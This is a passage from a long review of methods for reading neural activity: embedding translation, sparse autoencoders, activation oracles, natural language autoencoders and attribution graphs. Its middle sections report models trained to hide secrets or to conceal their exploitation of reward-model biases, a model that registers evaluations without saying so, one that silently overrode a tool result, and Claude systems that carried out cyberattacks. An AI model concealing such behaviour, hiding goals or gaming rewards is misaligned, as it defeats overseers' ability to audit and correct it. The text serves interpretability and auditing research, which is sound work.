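Jha and colleagues trained each translator on two sets of a million passages, with no passage in both sets. To test it, they translated an embedding and checked whether the closest of 8,192 candidates came from the same text. The table shows how often it did, with the source encoder on the left and the target along the top.

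| From / to | Granite | GTR | GTE | Stella | E5 | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite | — | 99% | 95% | 98% | 98% | 35% |
| GTR | 99% | — | 93% | 99% | 84% | 13% |
| GTE | 95% | 91% | — | 100% | 99% | 0% |
| Stella | 98% | 100% | 100% | — | 100% | 31% |
| E5 | 99% | 82% | 100% | 100% | — | 1% |
| CLIP | 72% | 27% | 0% | 61% | 1% | — |

The near-perfect scores among GTE, Stella and E5 are weak evidence for vec2vec, because all three are built on the same earlier model, BERT, and comparing their embeddings without translation works just as well. The better evidence comes from the other 14 combinations of text encoders, where the untranslated embeddings almost never match and vec2vec is right 82–100% of the time.

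The method does much worse with CLIP, which was trained on images as well as text. It also does worse on text unlike its training passages, which came from questions and Wikipedia answers. For the same 14 combinations, accuracy on medical records was between 1% and 60%. The method also needs a lot of data. When translating from GTE to GTR, 50,000 GTE embeddings were enough for 81% accuracy, but 10,000 gave only 1%.

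Training is unreliable too. Jha and colleagues ran it 15 times on a pair of unrelated encoders, and only three runs reached 80% accuracy in the time allowed. Their main results come from the best of several runs. A real thief would have no matching pairs for measuring accuracy, so they would need another way to recognise a good run.

Translated embeddings can reveal information about the original texts. Jha and colleagues used an existing method to reconstruct text from the translated embeddings of 50 emails from Enron, an energy company. For the best pairs of encoders, the language model GPT-4o classified 80% of the reconstructions as leaking information about the original, though any information counted as a leak. One email announcing that an expense report was ready for approval became a garbled phrase about an upcoming expense statement, which reveals the topic and little else.

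### A rotation is enough

Most of vec2vec's machinery turned out to be unnecessary. *mini-vec2vec* (Dar, 2025) uses a method much like the three-cluster example. It groups each encoder's embeddings into about 20 clusters, then matches clusters across encoders by comparing how similar each is to the others from its own encoder. It repeats this 30 times, because a single attempt is often wrong, and combines the results to pair each embedding with an average of several likely counterparts from the other encoder. It then calculates the rotation that best fits these pairs, uses it to find better counterparts and calculates the rotation again.

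This method was right 96–100% of the time for all 20 combinations of text encoders. It used 60,000 sentences and took less than ten minutes on a CPU, whereas vec2vec used two million sentences and took one to seven days on a GPU. The method sometimes settled on a worse solution for GTR and GTE, but it was still right about 90% of the time in those cases.

Dar's result is also stronger evidence than vec2vec's that the encoders organise texts similarly. Vec2vec's networks can bend and stretch one space to fit another, whereas a rotation leaves all distances unchanged. A near-rotation can only work this well if the distances between texts are already similar in both encoders.

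Schnaus, Dagès and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Geometry As A Rosetta Stone*, compared both methods with their own, which also starts by matching clusters. They measured the fraction of candidates that were closer than the correct one, so 0 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Averaged over ten pairs of text encoders, vec2vec scored 0.41, mini-vec2vec 0.0003 and the new method 0.0000. They averaged over runs instead of reporting the best one, which probably explains much of the difference from vec2vec's original results. So vec2vec is unreliable, but the results of the other two methods support the claim that text encoders can be matched without pairs.

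Before vec2vec, researchers had already used this idea to match words across languages, even ones as different as English and Finnish, by aligning networks' representations of the words without a bilingual dictionary (reviewed in *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*, 2026). Matching words is easier than matching documents in one respect, because two languages have many words with the same meaning, while two collections of documents may have no texts in common.

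### Decoding movement like a cipher

The neuroscientist Eva Dyer and colleagues used the same approach in 2017 to decode monkeys' movements from neural activity. They knew what kinds of movements the monkeys tended to make, and looked for a decoder whose outputs had the same overall distribution. Simple substitution ciphers, in which each letter stands for another, can be broken in a similar way. A codebreaker who knows that E is the most common letter in English can guess that the most common symbol stands for E, without seeing a message alongside its translation.

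According to Scientific American's *Cracking the Brain’s Enigma Code*, three macaques moved an arm or wrist to guide a cursor to targets while electrodes recorded about 100 neurons in motor cortex. Dyer's team trained the decoder without labels matching movements to neural activity. It predicted individual movements about as well as some basic decoders trained with labels, but Dyer said it was not yet competitive with the best ones. The typical movements it used came from the monkeys. For a paralysed person, researchers would need another source, such as other people.

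Symmetrical movements pose the same problem as the round cloud. If a monkey reaches equally often to targets spaced evenly around a circle, rotating every movement by the angle between two targets leaves the distribution unchanged, so a decoder could get every direction wrong and still produce a typical set of movements. *Hierarchical Optimal Transport for Multimodal Distribution Alignment* (2019) tested Dyer's method on recordings of reaching and found it competitive with many samples, but its accuracy fell quickly with fewer. The study's own method, which also matches clusters within the data, seemed better at resolving these symmetries.

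Researchers can use the same approach to correct for drift by aligning a new day's activity with activity from the day they trained the decoder. *Using adversarial networks to extend brain computer interface decoding accuracy over time* describes two adversarial methods that improved old decoders in monkeys without new labels. The improved decoders usually performed worse than decoders recalibrated with labels, especially after a long gap. This may be because the monkeys changed how they performed the task. For example, a monkey can put its hand in the same place with its wrist at a different angle, which changes the activity independently of any change in the electrodes.

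### What takes the place of structure and labels

Dyer's team and Jha's team both relied on knowing the statistics of what the activity represents, such as which movements are common or what people write about in English. They also assumed that the unknown system organises these things in a way that matches something known, which was the movements themselves for Dyer's team and another encoder for Jha's.

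In Jha and colleagues' main tests, the statistics were unusually easy to match because the passages for both encoders came from the same collection. A thief who trained a translator with Wikipedia text for the known encoder and stolen medical records for the unknown one might do much worse. Schnaus and colleagues tested this kind of mismatch with image and text encoders. When the images and captions came from the same collection, an average of 15% of candidates were closer than the correct match. With captions from a different collection, the figure rose to 24%, still well below the 50% expected from chance.

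The assumption that different systems organise things similarly is known as the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, after a 2024 paper of that name by Huh, Cheung and colleagues. They argue that AI models are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. As image and language models get larger, they increasingly represent the same things as similar. A picture of a dog and a sentence about a dog have nothing in common as raw data, so Huh and colleagues attribute this convergence to the world that both represent.

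In *Platonic Representations in the Human Brain*, Marcos-Manchón, Jha and Fuentemilla (2026) found surprising support in brain scans of eight people looking at thousands of photographs. They trained a separate encoder for each person, using only information about which scans were taken during viewings of the same photograph. They then used mini-vec2vec to find rotations between people who had seen different photographs. In a test with 515 photographs that everyone had seen, they could match one person's response to another's 78% of the time, or 82% after making the rotations for all eight people consistent with one another. Rotations fitted to photographs that both people had seen reached 88%, while guessing would be right 0.2% of the time.

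Marcos-Manchón and colleagues acknowledge that some of the similarity may come from the encoders, because every person's encoder had the same design and training objective. The result may still be useful for reading brain activity. *Latent Prediction Yields Cross-Subject Alignable Representations in Sensory-Evoked fMRI* (2026) reports a similar alignment that lets researchers use one person's decoder on another without retraining it. Movement areas also seem to be similar across animals. In *From monkeys to humans*, decoders of muscle activity worked almost as well on a different monkey as on the same monkey in another session (average R² of 0.53 versus 0.55), but the alignment method needs matched data.

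### How far the similarity goes

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, argue that some of the apparent convergence comes from how researchers measure it. If researchers compare every layer of one network with every layer of another and keep the highest score, networks with more layers are more likely to score highly by chance. According to *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), Gröger and colleagues corrected for this by comparing the scores with those from shuffled data. After the correction, measures of overall similarity mostly stopped rising with model size. Larger models still matched each other more closely on which items were near neighbours, but not on how far apart those items were.

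Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) reply in *From Plato to Aristotle* that the correction itself can remove the trend in overall similarity, so whether models converge globally is still open.

*Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) found that image and language models agreed less about an item's few nearest neighbours when the collection grew from 1,024 items to millions, though their agreement about the nearest 1% stayed stable. In a small collection, the nearest neighbour of a beach photograph may be any other beach, while in a huge one it may have to show the same kind of waves and people. The two kinds of model may therefore agree about broad categories but not about details.

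This fits Schnaus and colleagues' results, in which unpaired translation from images to text captured broad categories and scenes but rarely found the exact caption. With 15% of candidates closer than the correct one, the right caption would rank about 150th out of 1,000. CLIP, which learned from 400 million matched images and captions, would usually rank it first or second.

Some similarity may also come from the networks' design. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) found that language models with random weights were more similar to one another than trained ones, so similarity scores alone are weak evidence that models have learned the same things about the world. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) also warns that the apparent alignment may partly reflect spurious correlations. A translator could not find the right text among 8,192 candidates more than 95% of the time by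 chance. But the text encoders are all transformers trained on large amounts of text, so this result does not show that very different systems would match equally well. Testing the translation on untrained encoders would help show how much of the match comes from their shared design.

Unpaired translation can work even if the hypothesis is not true of all systems, as long as the two systems in question are similar enough. Schnaus and colleagues found that similarity varies a lot. Across pairs of models from seven scientific fields, a standard measure of similarity explained 69% of the variation in how well the translation worked. However, calculating that measure requires matched examples, and they know of no reliable way to tell from unpaired data whether two systems are similar enough. A few matched examples are therefore useful for checking and improving a translation, even when the method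 can run without them. With up to 20 matched images and captions, their method's error was at least 14 times lower than that of the best earlier method given the same examples.

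## Language models, where every weight is available

The thief who stole a database of embeddings could not run the encoder or see its weights. Researchers who study a language model with public weights, or one that their own company built, can run the model and see its weights. They can also copy the model, retrain the copy, and calculate how a small change to any unit would affect the output. But they don't know what structure the model has learned, so most of their methods either ignore the weights or use them without anyone understanding them.

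| Method | What it needs besides recorded activations | What it produces |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | Labels for one property | A reading of that property |
| Sparse autoencoder | Nothing | A few active items from a learned dictionary |
| Activation oracle | A copy of the model and questions with known answers | An answer to a question |
| Natural language autoencoder | Two copies of the model and some summaries of text | A written description |
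| Jacobian lens | The weights of the later layers | A list of words |
| Attribution graph | The weights and a dictionary of features | The main steps from input to output |

### Finding features without labels

A probe can find only a property that somebody has thought to label. For a sparse autoencoder, researchers run a large amount of text through a model, record the activations at one layer, and train a small separate network to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few dictionary items:

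activation ≈ strength 1 × direction 1 + strength 2 × direction 2 + …

Each direction is a list of numbers as long as the activation itself, and most of the strengths are zero. In the standard version, training adjusts the dictionary to reduce two costs at once:

loss = squared error of the rewritten activation + λ × sum of the strengths

The number λ sets how much the second term counts toward the loss. In an invented example, suppose that each activation consists of two numbers and the dictionary has three items, with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The activation (1.2, 1.6) is 1.2 times the first direction plus 1.6 times the second, and these strengths add up to 2.8. It is also 2 times the third direction. Both versions reproduce the activation without error, so the loss is lower when the autoencoder uses the third item alone, because its strength of 2 is less than 2.8.

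Researchers call these items features and work out what each one stands for from the text that activates it most. Early autoencoders had features for DNA sequences and legal terms, for example.

The dictionary has more items than the activation has numbers because of the superposition hypothesis, according to which a network represents more features than it has units by giving each feature its own direction. This works as long as only a few features are active at once. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* used a dictionary of 73,728 items for activations of 2,304 numbers in one layer of Google's model Gemma-2-2B.

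Training an autoencoder requires assuming that activations are sums of a few directions, but it doesn't require knowing the model's weights. The autoencoder's loss can be low even if the model doesn't use those directions. This is a real risk, since most types of autoencoder recovered fewer than a tenth of the known features in artificial data.

### Similar scores from random weights

Heap, Lawson and colleagues tested whether autoencoders reveal what a model has learned in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025). They trained autoencoders on Pythia, a family of language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of the same models whose weights they had replaced with random numbers with the same average and spread as the originals. These random models have learned nothing, so any features the autoencoders find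 in them cannot reveal learned structure.

To score a feature, the researchers had another language model read text that activated the feature and write an explanation. They then gave that model examples with certain tokens marked, and it used the explanation to judge whether the marks were in the right places. In many settings, trained and random models had similar scores. Scores fell to near chance only in a control condition that replaced each token's usual input with random noise, so that the same word produced a different input every time.

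This control suggests that the similarity may come partly from the text itself. Any particular word is absent from most passages, so text already has the structure that autoencoders are trained to find, with only a few of very many items active at once. A random network may largely preserve this structure, so an autoencoder could find a feature for the word "river" in a network that has learned nothing about rivers. The features fit this explanation, since those from random models mostly responded to one or a few tokens at every depth, while those from trained models responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers.

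So training does make a difference, but the usual scores don't reflect it. Heap and colleagues also found a larger gap between trained and random models when the models were small, and they cite an earlier study in which the scores clearly separated trained from random one-layer models. Another earlier study used autoencoders on chess-playing models and found much more meaningful structure in trained networks than in random ones. An answer in the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE = dead salmon news?* summarises replies from interpretability researchers, who accepted the result but attributed part of it to the scoring procedure. The person who wrote the answer was not very surprised that autoencoders learn features of the data rather than of the model.

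*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* reports a similar problem with the autoencoders themselves. The researchers used a trained language model but kept parts of the autoencoder at or near their random starting values. These restricted autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability, and fully trained ones scored 0.90. In a test of making targeted edits to the model, the restricted autoencoders scored 0.73 and the fully trained ones 0.72.

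An explanation of a feature can correctly predict which text activates it without revealing anything the model learned. Heap and colleagues recommend comparing every explanation's score with one from a model with random weights, which would at least show how much of the score comes from the text.

### Asking a copy of the model

An activation oracle is a language model that answers written questions about another model's activations. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) made theirs from copies of the models they wanted to read. The copy receives a question, such as whether a passage is positive, and some placeholder tokens. In an early layer, the researchers add a recorded activation to each placeholder's own activation, after rescaling the two to the same size.

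The copies were trained on about a million examples with known answers. Some questions were about hidden instructions given to the target model, such as to behave like a pirate. Others were yes-or-no questions about a text, and the rest asked for the words just before or after the recorded passage. For a model with 8 billion parameters, training took only ten hours on one GPU.

The most demanding tests used target models that other researchers had trained to keep a secret. Some of these models give hints about a secret word but never say it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that uses the model's internals. In another test, the target model follows coded instructions without revealing them. The oracle identified these instructions 59% of the time, compared with 52% for the best earlier method of that kind. The oracles' training included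 no activations from the secret-keeping models. Still, the oracle is far from dependable at naming the secret word, and on one of the three secret-keeping tasks it did no better than the best method that uses only the target's written output.

Someone who uses an oracle has to know what to ask. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, removed this requirement by training one network, the verbaliser, to describe an activation in a short text, and a second, the reconstructor, to recover the activation from that text alone. The two train together to reduce the reconstruction error:

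loss = average squared distance between the original activation and the reconstructed one

The verbaliser writes descriptions of each activation, and training makes it more likely to write descriptions that lead to accurate reconstructions. Meanwhile, the reconstructor learns to reconstruct activations more accurately from those descriptions. The researchers measure accuracy as the fraction of variance explained, which works like the R² used for the worm and equals 1 for a perfect reconstruction.

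Both networks start as copies of the target model, although the reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one that produced the activation. Before training, the verbaliser wrote nonsense because it had never received an activation from a later layer as an input. The researchers therefore first had another model summarise many passages. They trained the verbaliser to produce each summary from the activation at the end of the passage, and the reconstructor to produce that activation from the summary. After this warm-up, the two networks together explained 0.3–0.4 of the variance. Further training raised this to 0.6–0.8.

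A copy of the target model has all of the target's learned structure, including whatever links its activations to words, so researchers can train the copy to describe the target's activity without understanding any of that structure. Neuroscientists have no equivalent, because nobody can copy a person's cortex.

Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, show that a copy of a model can be much better at reading its activations than a different model. They used an earlier method, similar to an activation oracle, to answer six types of factual question from Llama 3.1's activations. A copy of Llama was right 41–84% of the time, depending on the type of question. Ministral, a different model of about the same size, was right only 0–20% of the time, even though they had trained it on Llama's activations. A better translation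 between the two models might narrow this gap, since a simple rotation was enough to match text encoders.

### What the descriptions revealed

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used natural language autoencoders while checking Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. An early version sometimes answered English messages in another language. In one case it answered in Russian, and the autoencoders' descriptions mentioned Russian even before the user's message had mentioned vodka. The model still answered in Russian when the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne". This led them to suspect faulty training data, and they found examples in which someone had translated the question into English but not the answer.

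The descriptions also referred to tests that the model never mentioned in its own writing. The researchers examined 50 random tokens from each response and flagged the response if any of the 50 descriptions referred to an evaluation. They flagged more than 5% of responses on 10 of 16 evaluations. On seven of those 10, the model never wrote that it might be in a test. They also flagged two of 50 ordinary coding conversations, both of which were about designing evaluations.

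The descriptions also contain false statements. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a source that the text did not mention, the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*. For a poem about a rabbit, the descriptions quoted earlier lines that did not exist. Such errors remained about as common throughout training, even as the reconstructions improved. Statements about the general theme were more reliable than names and quotations, and statements that recurred at several nearby tokens were more likely to be true. The researchers therefore read the descriptions for recurring themes and check any important conclusion with another method.

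These checks are possible because anyone can compare a statement about the text with the text itself. A statement that the model suspects it is being tested can't be checked this way, and the error rate for statements about the text may not apply to it.

### Internal state or repeated input

Even a correct description may not reveal anything about the target's internal state. The verbaliser may have recovered the input text from the activation and described that, or it may have answered from its own knowledge. Li and colleagues found evidence of both problems in two methods older than activation oracles, Patchscopes and LIT. Patchscopes inserts activations into a model without training it for the task, while LIT trains the model to answer questions about the activations.

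Earlier studies tested such methods with questions like which currency a country uses. Li and colleagues gave Llama the same questions and the original text, but no activations. It got 64% right, the same as LIT and well above Patchscopes' 38%. So a good score on these questions is no evidence that a method reads anything beyond the input.

They then trained a target model on biographies of fictional people, which included each person's favourite food and sport. The verbaliser had never seen the biographies, so it could answer correctly only by reading the answer from the target's activations or by guessing. When the names and attributes were all invented, both methods scored zero.

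Li and colleagues also tried the reverse, with a verbaliser that had learned about the invented people and a target that had not. A faithful method should then find nothing. But 12–45% of the time, LIT gave the answers the verbaliser had learned, and Patchscopes did so 24–50% of the time. Lucky guesses probably explain some of this, because each question had at most ten possible answers and Patchscopes gets many attempts. Still, the result shows that a fluent description can come from the verbaliser rather than the target.

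Karvonen and colleagues' secret-word tests partly address this criticism. The word was not in the prompt, and their oracle was a copy of the original model, which had not learned the secret. They also report that their oracles could recover biographical facts a target model had learned in later training. The more varied training data probably helped, since adding types of training task usually improved their results.

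Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles in 2026 and were more cautious about them. Rewording a question slightly could change an oracle's score by ten percentage points in either direction. The oracles also gave confident, made-up answers. When asked about a response to a request for help bypassing electronic locks, one gave an unrelated explanation about memorable brand names. These oracles had fairly simple training, so better-trained ones may make fewer such errors. But the question always gives an oracle something to build a plausible answer around, a hint that a verbaliser doesn't receive.

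Verbalisers have a different weakness, which comes from the training objective. The reconstructor starts as a copy of the target's early and middle layers. If a description quoted the original text, the reconstructor could process the quotation much as the target had processed the original, and produce nearly the same activation. A verbaliser could therefore score highly by only repeating the original text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found some word-for-word quotations. But the descriptions have fewer than 500 tokens, and many activations came from longer texts, so the verbaliser could not have copied those texts in full.

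The two networks could also have developed a private code that people would misread. To test for this, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their parts or translated them into French. None of these changes reduced the reconstruction score much, so most of the information appears to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

The evidence that descriptions reflect the model's state comes mainly from interventions. When the researchers made a test prompt more realistic, the descriptions tended to mention evaluations less often, but a verbaliser that only repeated the input could have produced the same result because the prompt had changed. The researchers also kept the prompts fixed and added or subtracted an activation direction associated with being tested. References to evaluations rose and fell accordingly, even on evaluations where the model never wrote about being tested.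 In another experiment, the user asked for odd numbers but the model gained a reward for even ones. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions, converted the edited descriptions back into activations, and used these to alter the model's state. The model then gave odd numbers more often.

One of the most impressive results is harder to interpret. Other Anthropic researchers had trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 on documents about a fictitious Oxford study. The study listed 52 supposed biases of reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. They then trained Haiku to exploit many of these biases, for instance by putting chocolate in recipes, and to conceal that it was doing so. An AI agent with a natural language autoencoder could discover the reason for this behaviour without seeing the training data, whereas sparse autoencoders did not reliably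 help.

However, the verbaliser began as a copy of the altered model, so it had also learned about the Oxford study. When its descriptions named the study, that information may have come from its own weights. Such descriptions are still useful to an auditor because they reveal something the target has learned, but they are weaker evidence that the study influenced the target when it suggested chocolate. The activations did make some difference to the descriptions, because a verbaliser trained on a later layer mentioned individual biases but not reward models.

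### Calculating through the weights

Methods that use the weights directly can show what an activation is likely to cause later in the computation. The Jacobian lens, which Anthropic's interpretability team introduced in 2026, turns an activation from the middle of a model into a list of words. An older method, the logit lens, treats the activation as if it came from the last layer and calculates which words it would favour. The result can be misleading because the layers in between would have changed the activation.

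A Jacobian is a table showing how much a slight increase in each number in an earlier activation would change each number in a later one. A computer calculates it by working backwards from the later activation through the weights. The Jacobian lens averages these tables over many positions in text, then uses the average to estimate how the later layers will change an activation.

Suppose an activation halfway through the model is (3, 1). At the last layer, the first number favours the word "red" and the second favours "blue", so the logit lens gives "red". Suppose also that the later layers typically turn each unit of the first number into two units of the second, and each unit of the second into one unit of the first. A lens that accounts for this change estimates the final activation as (1, 6) and gives "blue".

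Some positions in the text produce very noisy tables, which make the average less accurate. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version of the lens that sorts activations into clusters, calculates a table for each cluster, and combines the tables using learned weights that mostly discard the bad ones. It more reliably finds the intermediate values that a model uses in its reasoning. As with a copied verbaliser, people can use it without understanding the weights.

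Attribution graphs are meant to show how the model arrived at one particular answer, which an average over many texts cannot do. Two papers on them, *Circuit Tracing* and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, appeared in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread in March 2025. Researchers first describe the activations as features from a learned dictionary. They then use the weights to estimate how much each active feature contributed to later features and to the answer.

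Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used such a graph to investigate a puzzling response from Claude Opus 4.6. A user gave the model an arithmetic problem whose answer is 491 and asked it to use a code tool. The researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and did not mention the conflict.

This example, with invented numbers, shows what knowing the weights adds. Two features are active when the model produces its answer, and each affects how much higher the model scores 491 than 492.

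| Feature | Source | Activity | Effect per unit of activity | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Ends in 91" | The model's own calculation | 4 | +0.9 | +3.6 |
| "Ends in 92" | The tool's result | 6 | −0.4 | −2.4 |

The contributions add up to +1.2, so the model writes 491. Someone who saw only the activity would know both numbers were present, but might guess that the more active one, 92, would determine the answer. The effects per unit, which come from the weights, show that "ends in 91" has more influence here.

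The same calculation works one step further back. If the digits in the question account for 3 of the 4 units of activity in "ends in 91", they contribute 3 × 0.9 = 2.7 to the preference for 491 through that feature. The graph thus connects the question to an intermediate result and the intermediate result to the answer. Researchers can test this by removing the "ends in 91" feature. The total would then be −2.4, and the model should write 492.

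In the real case, the explanation came first from the natural language autoencoder, whose descriptions indicated that the model had worked out 491 before using the tool and then relied on that answer. The attribution graph supported this explanation. Features for "ends with 91" were active while the model read the question, and when it wrote the answer, it drew on both the tool's result and its own, but more strongly on its own. The descriptions also referred to deception, but only at the token where the model answered. The researchers took this to mean that the model had registered the discrepancy, not that it had planned to deceive.

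An attribution graph is still only a partial explanation. It covers a single response, so another arithmetic problem might involve different steps. Its effects per unit are exact only for small changes, so they may not accurately predict what happens when a whole feature is removed. Its features come from a learned dictionary, and if the dictionary has the wrong features, as it often did in tests on artificial data, the graph may describe steps the model does not take. Individual features can also have good explanations in random models, so a good explanation does not guarantee that a feature takes part in a learned computation.

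The weights can also help researchers decide which features matter. In the May edition of *Circuits Updates*, Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026) report that a feature's connections to later parts of the model predict whether changing the feature will alter the model's behaviour.

### Whether full reverse engineering is necessary

Researchers at two of the leading AI companies used to aim for much more than partial readings. Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) that it had moved away from "ambitious reverse-engineering". It now chooses problems directly relevant to making advanced AI safe and measures progress by how well its methods perform on test tasks. The team called on other researchers to do the same. Neel Nanda, who leads the team, began a talk on the change, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, with Anthropic's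 work on whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 could tell that it was being tested. That work answered a practical question without a complete account of the model.

Anthropic's interpretability team announced a similar change a year later. According to Lindsey (2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*), the team had mainly aimed to break models down into understandable components and describe how these interact to produce behaviour. It now concentrates on research likely to help with safety within about 18 months. One reason is that newer models solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so people who read only a model's text may miss more, and inspecting its activations directly becomes more urgent. Another is that Claude and other AI systems have carried out unwanted actions, including cyberattacks on real systems, and investigators need to know what led to them.

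Both teams changed direction because of what they thought would be useful soon. Neither change shows that full reverse engineering is impossible, or that the partial methods can do everything it could. In the tool example, the written descriptions gave a plausible explanation in a readable paragraph, but the researchers still checked it with a method that follows the computation more closely. A team that only wants to notice suspicious behaviour may not need this check every time. To rule out a hidden motive, however, it would need to know that its tools had missed nothing important, and none of the methods here can establish that.

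Some researchers still pursue the fuller aim. *Reverse engineering*, part of an overview of AI safety research, estimates that the equivalent of 100 to 200 people work on it full time. One of its most optimistic defenders is Nick Cammarata, who works at the AI company Goodfire and whose earlier work included rebuilding a network's curve detectors by hand. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, 2026) argues that researchers were wrong to give up on individual neurons, the units of an artificial network.

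Researchers turned to sparse autoencoders largely because many neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things. The best-known such neuron, in the image network InceptionV1, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. People took this as evidence of superposition, in which a network packs unrelated features into the same neurons. Cammarata now thinks the neuron responded to a V shape that cats and cars share, according to a report in *Media Monitor* (2026).

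He also blames InceptionV1's design for much of the confusion. Researchers who first studied it could make sense of almost none of the neurons in its last layer. He finds that 99–100% of the neurons in that layer are easy to interpret when the model uses later improvements to the architecture, with the same size and training data. If he is right, a network's architecture partly determines how readable its learned structure is, and people could choose architectures that make it easier to read.

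In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) report that neurons in language models are sparsely active, that short descriptions can capture what they do, and that people can predict when they will be active. A neuron may still have more than one role. One responds mainly to Colorado and, in rare cases, to tornadoes. To identify such roles, the team examines both the text that activates a neuron and the small circuits it belongs to. Whittington and Dorrell make a similar argument about brains, that single neurons can reveal more about an algorithm than the overall shape of the activity.

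*Media Monitor*, citing MIT Technology Review, quotes two critics of Cammarata's essay. Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch that leaves the underlying problems as hard as before. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that people understand less than 0.01% of what happens inside the most capable models.

Cammarata calls his view a working hypothesis. Even if it is correct, readable neurons would supply only the parts of an explanation. Jonas and Kording knew the exact rule that every transistor in the 6502 follows, but still could not work out how the chip fetches and carries out instructions. Neurons with recognisable roles would be a much better starting point than transistors, because researchers who know that a neuron detects a V shape, for example, already know something about the computation. They would still have to work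 out how millions of neurons combine, and test their explanation by predicting what the model does when they change its parts.

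## Changing activity in brain tissue and in language models

Changing a neural system's activity requires more structural knowledge than reading it when researchers want to predict what a new intervention will do. A decoder only has to recognise patterns that the system produces anyway, but an intervention may push the system into a state it has never been in, where its response depends on connections that ordinary recordings reveal little about. When researchers can try an intervention and observe the result, they have often succeeded with very little structural knowledge.

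### Predicting what light will do to mouse cortex

*Biologically informed cortical models predict optogenetic perturbations* (Sourmpis, Petersen and colleagues, 2026) fitted artificial networks to recordings from mouse cortex, with each unit standing for one recorded neuron. It then used the networks to predict the effects of silencing parts of the cortex with light. The fitting used no trials with light.

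The team compared standard networks, in which any unit could excite or inhibit any other, with constrained networks that included some general knowledge about cortex. In the constrained networks, each neuron either excited all its targets or inhibited all of them, a rule called Dale's law. Inhibitory neurons connected only to neurons in their own area. Connections between areas were sparser than those within an area, and neurons communicated in brief spikes. These constraints contain far less information than a wiring diagram, which would show which particular neurons connect.

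The researchers first tested the method on two simulated circuits whose wiring they knew. Each circuit had two areas, A and B, with 250 neurons each. Signals travelled only from A to B in the one-way circuit, and in both directions in the two-way circuit. The two circuits' ordinary activity was almost identical. A stimulus activated both areas in about half the trials, and both stayed quiet in the rest.

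The researchers then stimulated or silenced area B and measured how much this changed the share of trials in which A became active. The constrained networks' predictions were off by 7 percentage points on average, compared with 48.5 for the standard networks. For example, silencing B barely affected A in the original circuits but made A active in every trial in the standard networks.

Yet the standard networks had reproduced the ordinary trials slightly better. The table shows the distance between predicted and actual activity in area A, so lower numbers are better.

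| Network | Ordinary trials | Light, one-way circuit | Light, two-way circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constrained | 0.18–0.19 | 0.25 | 0.28 |
| Constrained, but without Dale's law | 0.18 | 0.86 | 2.21 |
| Constrained, but with inhibition between areas | 0.18–0.20 | 0.54 | 1.19 |
| Constrained, but without spikes | 0.17–0.18 | 0.19 | 0.46 |
| Constrained, but without sparser links between areas | 0.19–0.20 | 1.37 | 0.19 |
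| Standard | 0.16–0.17 | 1.15 | 1.22 |

Anyone choosing a network by its fit to ordinary recordings would have picked the standard one. Dropping Dale's law or allowing inhibition between areas made the predictions much worse in both circuits. Removing the spikes made no significant difference overall. The 1.37 for networks without sparser links is too uncertain to mean much, because its margin of error is larger than the number.

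### Why signs and local inhibition mattered

In these experiments, light silences an area indirectly by activating its inhibitory neurons, which then suppress their neighbours. To predict the result, a network needs the right connections from those inhibitory neurons, and ordinary recordings may not be enough to determine those connections.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that area B contains an excitatory neuron E and an inhibitory neuron I that are always equally active. When both are at 10, a neuron in area A receives an input of 10. At least three sets of connections could produce this input, but each would produce a different input just after light raises I to 20, before I has had time to suppress E.

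| Input to the neuron in A | Ordinary trial (E = 10, I = 10) | Light on (E = 10, I = 20) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 × E | 10 | 10 |
| 2 × E − 1 × I | 10 | 0 |
| 1 × I | 10 | 20 |

Dale's law rules out the last row, because an inhibitory neuron can't excite its target. Keeping inhibition local also rules out the middle row, because the inhibitory neuron then can't reach area A, so only the correct connections remain. Sourmpis and colleagues explain their result in much the same way. In the constrained networks, the direct effect of a stimulated cell always has the right sign and stays within the right area. They suspect that spikes would matter more for interventions that depend on precise timing. So the usefulness of a piece of structural knowledge depends partly on the intervention.

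The team then used recordings and experiments with light from an earlier study of real mice. The mice had learned to lick a spout after a sound if something had touched one of their whiskers a second earlier. The researchers fitted networks of 1,500 neurons from six areas of cortex, and judged from the shape of each neuron's spikes whether it was excitatory or inhibitory. They used the networks to predict how silencing each area at different moments would change how often the mice licked. The constrained networks were off by 16 percentage points on average and the standard ones by 21.

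The improvement is significant but much smaller than in the simulated circuits. The constrained networks accurately estimated the effect of silencing three of the six areas and underestimated it for the other three. One likely reason is that the model left out many neurons and several areas of the real cortex, whereas the researchers had recorded every neuron in the simulated circuits.

### Reactivating a memory

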